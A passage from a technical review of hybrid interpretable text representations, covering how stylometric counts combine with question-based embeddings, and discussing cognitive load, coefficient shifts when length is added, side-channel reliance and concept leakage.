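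Averaging the two scores raises AUC from 0.85 to 0.99 where EditLens is weak, but lowers it from 0.97 to 0.94 where EditLens is strong. A model trained to weight each score differently might avoid this loss. Surface statistics can therefore improve an opaque detector, but this test includes no question-type features.

### Joining counts with a learned encoder

*StyleDecipher* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2025) detects machine-written text by having GPT-3.5 rewrite a passage and measuring the changes. The method assumes that a language model changes human writing more than machine-written text. It uses three features: how many n-grams the original and the rewrite share, how few edits separate them, and the cosine similarity of their opaque embeddings. If a rewrite turned "My train was late again" into "My train was delayed again", one of five words would change, so the edit feature, counted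 in words, would be 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. Gradient boosting then classifies the passage from these features.

StyleDecipher's AUCs average 0.891 across news, code, student essays and Yelp reviews. The paper has no ablation that removes either the embedding or the two surface features. The closest substitute is a comparison with RAIDAR, an older detector that also has a model rewrite the text but relies on edit distances. RAIDAR averages 0.871. StyleDecipher is ahead by 4 points on news and essays and 1 point on reviews, and slightly behind on code. Differences other than the embedding may explain some of these gaps.

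The paper's only ablation replaces Sentence-BERT, the encoder used to calculate similarity. The average AUC falls to 0.845 with TF-IDF vectors and to 0.879 with BERT. A better encoder therefore helps, but the ablation doesn't show how much the surface features contribute. Li and colleagues also tested robustness by mixing machine-written and human text at a ratio of four to one. On Yelp reviews, StyleDecipher's AUC fell by 4.75%, less than that of the competing detectors. The features are easy to understand, but they describe how a text changes when it is rewritten, so they don't identify the habits of style that marked it as machine-written.

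*Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification* (Zeng, Alipoormolabashi and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network to correct a similarity score based on surface statistics. The initial score, s, is the cosine similarity of two texts' Gram2vec features, which number more than 600 and include the frequencies of function words and pairs of parts of speech. The network learns to predict y − s, where y is 1 for the same author and −1 for different authors. The final score is s plus this prediction. In one example, two passages of fan fiction by the same author had a similarity of only 0.20. The network added 0.82, raising the score above the threshold of 0.5.

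| Dataset (AUC) | Gram2vec | Gram2vec + correction from LUAR | LUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Fan fiction | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Pikabu comments (Russian) | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The corrected system closes 81% to 95% of the gap between the counts and LUAR on the English datasets, and beats LUAR on the Russian one. These percentages are not comparable with the share of the gap that a readable hybrid closes, because the correction is opaque and acts as a side channel.

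The ablation varies the input to the correcting network. With neural embeddings alone, the AUCs on the three English datasets were 0.73, 0.84 and 0.74. Appending the Gram2vec features to the embeddings raised them by at most 0.03. The final version adds an attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each input, and its AUCs were 0.80, 0.90 and 0.87. Simply appending the features was therefore a poor way to use them here. Zeng and colleagues did not test the attention layer without the Gram2vec features, so it may have produced most of the gain by itself.

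### The combination nobody has measured

Combining stylometric counts with LISA-type attributes appears to be untested. *Consistent yet Contextual* (Yadav, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) modelled 40,000 authors using LISA and, separately, 96 grammatical and lexical features. It described LISA as a complementary view of style but did not combine the two feature sets.

*IXAM* (Alshomary, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) uses both kinds of feature to explain the decisions of an opaque authorship model. It shows GPT-4o's descriptions of style next to Gram2vec features and highlights examples of each in the texts. Three graduate students who tried the tool preferred it to fixed explanations. Neither kind of feature contributes to the model's prediction, so the tool cannot show whether they predict better together.

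The scores from Rivera Soto and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how well a hybrid of LISA and TF-IDF would judge pairs. LISA scores 62.40, TF-IDF 64.45 and STAR 73.28. If LISA added nothing to TF-IDF, a well-weighted hybrid would score 64.45 and close 19% of the gap between LISA and STAR. Under the more optimistic assumption that the two carry independent, normally distributed signals, the hybrid would score about 68.7 and close 58% of the gap, which is still more than 4 points below STAR.

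The missing measurement is the AUC, on the same set of text pairs, of LISA alone, the counts alone, LISA with the counts, an opaque embedding alone, and that embedding with the same counts. Researchers would need to learn the weights from authors who do not appear in the test. They would also need to report results separately for pairs with no topic clues, because a hybrid could otherwise score well by recognising topics.

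## Whether people can still read the combined representation

A hybrid representation can be unreadable as a whole even if every entry has a plain name. Debot and Marra (2025) distinguish two requirements in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*. A prediction is representation-interpretable if it comes only from inputs whose meaning people understand, and functionally interpretable if people can follow the calculation that turns those inputs into a result. Debot and Marra work with images, but the distinction also applies to hybrid text representations.

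| Hybrid | Question-type entries | Surface entries | How it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk that a question gets a false answer | 17 | 4 | ordinal logistic regression |
| School level of science texts | 63 | 46 | logistic regression |
| Essay traits | about 18 | 81 | small neural network |
| Scientific abstracts | 62 | 1,500 | gradient boosting |
| Search with BM25 | 2,000 | 27,677 | weighted sum |

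Only the top two combine a fairly short list with a calculation that a person can check by hand. The classifier for abstracts has readable inputs, but Balek and colleagues tried settings with 100 to 1,000 decision trees, too many for anyone to follow. They used SHAP, a method that divides a finished prediction among the features, to find out which features mattered.

### How many entries a reader has to check

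Sun and colleagues measure the effort of reading a question embedding by its cognitive load, the number of questions a person must consider to see why two texts count as similar. For two vectors of yes/no answers, u and v, it is

cognitive load = Σ uᵢvᵢ

which counts the questions with a yes for both texts. The commuter's complaint and the letter to head office both mention time and express frustration, so their load is 2. On standard tests of sentence similarity, the average load was 449 for CQG-MBQA and 1,467 for questions written in QA-Emb's way. At five seconds per question, checking 449 of them would take 37 minutes for one pair of sentences.

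The bag of words had an average load of only 6 because two sentences share few words, so adding a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words would barely lengthen the explanation of a single comparison. The shared words may not be informative, though. The commuter's two texts share "my", "was", "the" and "for", none of which explains why they are alike. Explanations would also be longer for long documents, which would share many more words than sentences do.

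A large vocabulary is a bigger problem for someone who wants to know how a classifier works in general, because they have to look through all of the coefficients. A list of 27,677 words is too long to read, whereas the 29 questions that Benara and colleagues published fit on a page.

Oda and colleagues extended cognitive load to two more tasks. For clustering, they count the questions answered yes for every text in a cluster, and for search, those answered yes for both the query and the top-ranked passage. They designed their hierarchy of questions to reduce this number. Each specific question has a more general parent question, and the explanation shows the parents instead. Several specific questions often share a parent, so the reader has fewer questions to check. The similarity calculation still uses the specific answers, so performance doesn't change.

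For the search about low blood pressure, this replaced four shared questions with two, which ask whether the article is concerned with enhancing understanding or skills and whether it discusses physical or anatomical concepts. The shorter explanation is vaguer and may not be true. Oda and colleagues checked the replacements with a language model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another. For many pairs of levels, the model classified more than 67% of the specific questions as implying the general ones that replaced them, which leaves up to a third of those replacements in doubt.

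Oda and colleagues consider the third level of the hierarchy (3,462 questions) the best balance, because moving to the fourth (13,914) increased load sharply but improved performance only slightly. That is reasonable for similarity, where the third level scores half a point lower than the fourth. On search it scores 4.3 points lower, and the fourth level's score is already low at 31.6. Coarser questions might reduce search performance less in a hybrid with BM25, since BM25 would supply the specific words, but nobody has tested this.

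A stricter threshold for counting an answer as yes also reduces the load, but performance was best at a threshold of about 0.3, where the classifier needs only 30% confidence to record a yes. Oda and colleagues warn that low thresholds may record a yes where a person would say no. At a threshold of 0.7, general questions tended to work better than an equal number of specific ones, because most specific questions then get a no, which gives little information about the text.

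The measure needs a small extension to cover numerical statistics, because a statistic such as word count is never zero. If each statistic counts as one more item to check, the five statistics in the commuter example would raise the load from 2 to 7. That is a modest increase, and a few well-chosen statistics can be enough. Karjus and colleagues predicted punctuation grades from three counts, and three vocabulary measures detected machine-written text in new domains better than all 284 features together.

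When single words matter, a penalty such as the elastic net can select a few dozen of them, as it did for the questions in QA-Emb. The selection can be arbitrary when words have similar uses. A model may keep "late" and drop "delayed" because of a handful of training texts, and a reader could wrongly conclude that only "late" matters. A search system cannot drop most of its vocabulary, since the next query may contain any word in it. But each explanation involves only the words of one query, so the BM25 score for "train late board" has only three terms.

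Cognitive load here is a count of the items in a representation. Neither group of researchers measured how long people took to read one or what they understood. The count also gives every item equal weight, although a question such as "Is there an emphasis on the importance of variables?" takes more thought than a word.

### When a count stands for something else

A word count has an exact definition, but people usually read it as a sign of effort, detail or fluency, and the definition doesn't determine which of these it reflects. Balek and colleagues describe a similar problem with single words, drawing on their group's earlier attempt to learn if-then rules from the words in coronavirus abstracts.

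Many of those rules were too specific. A rule might depend on the word "mouse", which a reader could take as a sign that the researchers had experimented on animals. But the rule would miss abstracts that said "murine" or "rats", so each of these words would need its own rule. The group tried clustering similar rules, which helped only partly. LLM scoring allowed them to define features at the level of generality they wanted, such as whether the abstract refers to any experiments.

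The difference matters most when people want advice. Balek and colleagues used the features to learn action rules. Each rule pairs a description of texts that had a bad outcome with a description of similar texts that had a good one, and the difference between the two is the recommended change. One rule predicted that raising rigour from medium to high would move about 17% of all Czech articles from a poor grade (4 or 5) to a good one (1 or 2). An author can understand that recommendation, but a rule to add the word "mouse" would be useless.

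A readable rule can still be bad advice. The rule with the largest predicted effect on citations was for education articles to increase their rigour and stop mentioning reproducibility. This rule describes a pattern in the data, and the method does not show that following it would bring more citations. Its features are also Llama 2's judgements of an abstract, so rewording the abstract might change them without improving the research.

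Balek and colleagues also surveyed 41 people, including students, academics and business professionals. Each person read a short description of one of five datasets and its prediction task, then rated 20 features that a language model had proposed for it, from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (relevant).

| Average rating | Number of features |
|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | 27 |
| 3 to 4 | 50 |
| 2 to 3 | 19 |
| 1 to 2 | 4 |

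About three-quarters of the 100 features scored above the midpoint. With five datasets, only about eight people rated each feature, so individual averages are imprecise. The survey covered only LLM-scored features, so it can't show whether people find TF-IDF words or computed statistics less relevant. It also measured whether a feature seems to belong to a task, not whether people can understand a prediction that uses it. A more direct test would show people a hybrid's features and coefficients and ask them to predict its output for new texts.

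A large vocabulary can lead to over-specific rules, which is a good reason to avoid one, but summary statistics don't have this problem. Average sentence length, for example, applies to every text and needs no synonyms. It can stand for too many things, though, so a precise label helps. "Number of words" accurately describes a word count, while "level of detail" is an interpretation that someone would have to test. Counts are safest to use when they are close to the property people care about, as when the number of missing commas helps to explain a punctuation grade.

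### What adding length does to a question's coefficient

Coefficients are the main thing people read in a linear model, and adding a surface statistic can change them considerably. Suppose that four essays have these scores:

| Essay | Gives a concrete example | Length (hundreds of words) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 2 | 3.0 |
| B | no | 3 | 3.5 |
| C | yes | 3 | 3.8 |
| D | yes | 4 | 4.3 |

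The essays with an example average 4.05 and those without one average 3.25. A regression on the question alone therefore gives it a coefficient of 0.8. But essays B and C have the same length, and their scores differ by only 0.3. A regression on the question and length together fits all four scores exactly:

score = 2 + 0.3 × example + 0.5 × length

The change from 0.8 to 0.3 follows a general rule. Write q for the answer, L for length and y for the score. The long model, which includes length, is

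y = β₀ + β₁q + β₂L + u

where u is the part of the score that the model leaves unexplained. Length is itself related to the answer:

L = γ + δq + v

For a yes/no question, δ is the average length of the texts with a yes minus the average length of those with a no, and v is the remaining variation in length. Substituting this expression for L in the long model gives

y = (β₀ + β₂γ) + (β₁ + β₂δ)q + (β₂v + u)

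In an ordinary least-squares regression, u and v are uncorrelated with q in the data used for fitting. The short model, which leaves length out, therefore has exactly this coefficient for the question:

short-model coefficient = β₁ + β₂δ

Essays with an example are 100 words longer on average, so δ is 1 and the short-model coefficient is 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8. More than half of the apparent benefit of an example comes from length. With several questions in the model, the same formula holds for each question, but δ is that question's coefficient in a regression of length on all the questions. The formula is only approximate for penalised and logistic regressions.

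Adding length to the model can even change a coefficient's sign. Suppose that repetition lowers a score by 0.4 at equal length, each extra 100 words raises it by 0.5, and repetitive essays are 100 words longer on average. Without length in the model, the coefficient on repetition would be −0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = +0.1, so graders would seem to reward repetition. Including length corrects that impression. Tan and colleagues found a similar reversal in real arguments when they cut the replies in each pair to the same length.

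The smaller coefficient isn't always the better answer, though. Giving an example takes words, so the example itself may account for part of the extra length. The 0.8 is the right coefficient for a teacher who wants to know how much higher essays with examples score, while the 0.3 suits one deciding whether to replace 50 words of general discussion with a 50-word example, provided that the relationship is causal. A report on a hybrid can give both coefficients, since the difference between them shows how much of the question's apparent effect depends on length.

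Both coefficients in the long model become unstable when the question and length are strongly correlated. The regression learns their separate effects only from texts where they disagree, such as short essays with an example, and there may be few of these. If r is the correlation between the two features, the standard error of each coefficient grows by a factor of

1 ÷ √(1 − r²)

compared with uncorrelated features and the same amount of unexplained variation. The factor is 1.2 for a correlation of 0.5, 2.3 for 0.9 and 7.1 for 0.99. In the four essays the correlation is 0.71, which makes the standard errors 41% larger.

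Surface statistics often correlate strongly with each other, because the numbers of words, sentences and distinct words grow together. A yes/no question about content usually correlates less strongly with length. A regression might give the number of words a large positive coefficient and the number of sentences a large negative one, then reverse the signs when fitted to another sample, with almost the same predictions. A reader who interprets either coefficient alone would be interpreting noise. Ridge regression reduces these swings by sharing the effect among related features, but this makes each feature look less important than length really is.

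The simplest remedy is to keep one statistic from each closely related group. Refitting the model on random resamples of the texts then shows which of the remaining coefficients keep their sign and approximate size. Another check is to compute the effective dimensions of the feature set, roughly the number of independent ways in which the features vary, before and after adding a block of counts. This would show whether the counts add new information or mostly duplicate the questions. Arnaudo and colleagues found that the features they discovered from debates had more effective dimensions than those GPT-5.4 had proposed without seeing data.

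### When predictions bypass the questions

A hybrid model can predict from surface statistics as well as from the questions, so it might rely mostly on the statistics. Researchers have studied this problem in concept bottleneck models, which predict a set of named concepts from an image and then predict the outcome from those concepts. When the concepts are not enough to predict the outcome well, some designers add a side channel, usually a vector with no stated meaning that feeds directly into the final step. This improves accuracy, but the concepts may no longer explain the prediction.

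Debot and Marra measure reliance on the side channel with the Sidechannel Independence Score. They make each prediction twice, once normally and once with the side channel replaced by a value that doesn't depend on the image, such as the channel's average over the training data. The score is the share of images for which the predicted class stays the same.

They also use this comparison during training, adding a regularisation penalty that grows with the difference between the two predictions. The model therefore learns to use the side channel only when the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty. They tested this on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, with tasks such as predicting whether a person is young from attributes such as grey hair. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights in a linear model belonged to unnamed side-channel values. Adding it moved the large weights to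 the named attributes and reduced accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%.

The tradeoff between accuracy and independence from the side channel can be much more severe. On a task of adding two handwritten digits, the concepts (which digit is in each image) contain all the information needed, but a linear model can't combine them correctly. Linear models were either very accurate and completely dependent on the side channel, or independent of it and very inaccurate. A side channel can therefore make up for a predictor that is too simple as well as for missing concepts. Text hybrids could have the same problem if, for example, length helped only in essays that stay on topic.

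Another way to discourage bypassing is to switch the side channel off at random during training. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* and measured what share of the model's total predictive importance came from the concepts. Switching the channel off more often raised that share and made corrections more useful. When a person replaces a wrong concept value with the right one, the prediction can improve only if the model uses that concept.

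These tests also work for a hybrid of questions and counts. A researcher can replace each count with its training average and see how many predictions change. In the four-essay example, this fixes length at 300 words and gives predicted scores of 3.5 for essays without an example and 3.8 for essays with one. If the pass mark is 3.6, all four outcomes stay the same and the independence score is 100%. If the pass mark is 4.0, essay D fails and the independence score is 75%. The model is identical in both cases, so the average change in predicted scores is also worth reporting.

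In an image model, a low score means that people can't know the reason for many predictions, whereas in a hybrid it means that many predictions depend on properties such as length, which people can see and question. Debot and Marra remark that a side channel with an explicit human meaning would be a concept. By that standard, a word count is an ordinary readable input. It may be a bad reason for an essay grade, but a student can recognise it as the reason and object to it.

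Penalising the use of readable counts can also make the questions' coefficients misleading. As the penalty on length grows, the coefficient on length shrinks towards zero and the question's coefficient moves back from β₁ towards β₁ + β₂δ. In the essay example, the question about a concrete example would regain its misleading coefficient of 0.8. The model would appear to grade content but would still reward length through every question that correlates with it. If length is an unacceptable reason for a grade, it is better to fit the model with length included and then hold length at a fixed value when grading. This removes the direct effect of length without shifting it into the questions' coefficients.

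The second block is more like an opaque side channel when it is large or compressed. No one can take in the sum of 1,500 word weights spread over hundreds of trees, even though each word is familiar. Barlier and Skrlj's 50 unnamed mixtures of word weights are an opaque side channel, like the neural correction Zeng and colleagues used.

### Learning from an opaque model without a side channel

An opaque model can also improve a readable one during training without playing any part in its predictions. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) does this by distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. The teacher is a linear classifier on an opaque image embedding. The student predicts from concepts alone and is trained to match both the correct labels and the teacher's scores for all the classes. Those scores contain more information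 than a label because they also show which wrong classes the teacher scored highly.

| Image collection | Concepts only | Concepts, distilled | Opaque teacher | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 (objects) | 82.27% | 85.47% | 91.30% | 35% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 33.64% | 35.44% | 47.33% | 13% |

For text, the teacher could be a classifier trained on an opaque embedding and the student a regression on question answers and counts. The regression would have the same entries as before, so it would be no larger or harder to read. Distillation can find better coefficients for those entries, especially when labelled texts are scarce and the teacher can score unlabelled ones. But it can't add information that the entries lack, so if neither the questions nor the counts distinguish two texts, the student must give them the same prediction, however the teacher scores them. Distillation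 and surface statistics therefore solve different problems, and a hybrid could use both.

Tapli and colleagues caution that distilled models still need to be checked for leakage. A student's concepts may have sensible names but also carry other information that helps the student match the teacher.

### Leakage in predicted answers

Leakage makes the bypass invisible, because the extra information travels inside the named features. Tapli and colleagues demonstrate an extreme case. They replaced the concepts in a linear image model with random strings of letters, and it still classified more than 85% of ImageNet100 images correctly. If W₁ turns an image vector f(x) into concept values and W₂ turns those values into class scores, then the prediction is

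W₂W₁f(x) = Wf(x)

where W is simply the product of the two matrices. The concept layer has no effect of its own when there are enough concepts to preserve the vector, so it doesn't matter what anyone calls them. Adding a non-linear step made the names matter more. With irrelevant concepts, accuracy then fell by about 25 points, to roughly 60%, but guessing among 100 classes would be right only 1% of the time.

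CQG-MBQA has a similar structure, since small classifiers predict its answers from an opaque vector. The classifiers are non-linear and their answers are rounded to 0 or 1, both of which limit leakage. But each classifier learns to use whatever in the vector correlates with a yes answer in its training texts. If texts that explain a process are usually long, the classifier for "Is there a clear intent to explain a concept or process?" may partly detect length.

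In the test by Sun and colleagues, these classifiers agreed with the language model 96% of the time, but always predicting no would have agreed 88% of the time, because 88% of the language model's answers were no. When a classifier predicted yes, the language model agreed only 74% of the time. To understand why two texts are similar, a reader checks the questions answered yes for both. If the errors in the two texts were independent, both answers would be right for only about 55% of those questions. A false yes can still help prediction if the text resembles those with a true yes, but it gives the reader a wrong explanation.

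The large number of questions adds to the risk. Each answer carries only one bit, but 16,000 answers calculated from a vector of 1,024 numbers could together preserve much of the vector's information. Cosine similarity over the answers recovers only part of this information, as the low search scores show. A regression trained on all the answers could recover more.

Kalampalikis and colleagues define leakage as the accuracy a model achieves beyond that of the best possible predictor using the true concept values. They tested it on pictures of clothing with eight general categories, such as "tops", which can't separate a T-shirt from a pullover. The true categories allow an accuracy of at most 60%, but an ordinary concept bottleneck model reached 91.19%, a leakage of 31 points. The model passed on its confidence in each category as a decimal, and the exact decimals helped to identify the garment.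 Accuracy stayed below 60% in models that rounded the values to yes or no, and in a model that kept the decimals but let each category influence only the garments it covers.

The equivalent test for text compares two sets of answers to the same questions. A researcher would have a language model answer the questions directly for a few thousand texts, predict the answers for the same texts from the opaque embedding, and train one regression on each set. If the regression trained on predicted answers does better on new texts, the difference is evidence of leakage. The language model's direct answers can leak too, so careful human answers to a sample would be a better standard.

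A more specific test can show whether the answers already carry length:

1. Train a ridge regression to predict the logarithm of word count from the predicted answers, and measure on new texts how much of the variation it explains.
2. Repeat this with the language model's direct answers. Some relationship is legitimate, because detailed explanations really are longer.
3. Compare the results. If the predicted answers explain 70% of the variation in length and the direct answers explain 40%, the other 30 points probably come from the embedding.
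4. Apply the padding test suggested for essay scoring to some of the texts, and count how many answers change.

The first three steps should use texts from a single source. In a mixed collection, answers about the subject can reveal whether a text is a forum post or a scientific abstract, and that alone predicts its length. In the fourth step, any changed answer would be an error, and errors in a consistent direction would show that the classifiers respond to length.

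If the predicted answers already encode text length, adding the word count may barely improve accuracy. It can still make the hybrid easier to read, because the regression can then assign the effect of length to the word count instead of spreading it over thousands of questions about other things. The word count needs a lighter penalty than the answers, or the regression will leave much of the effect spread over those questions.
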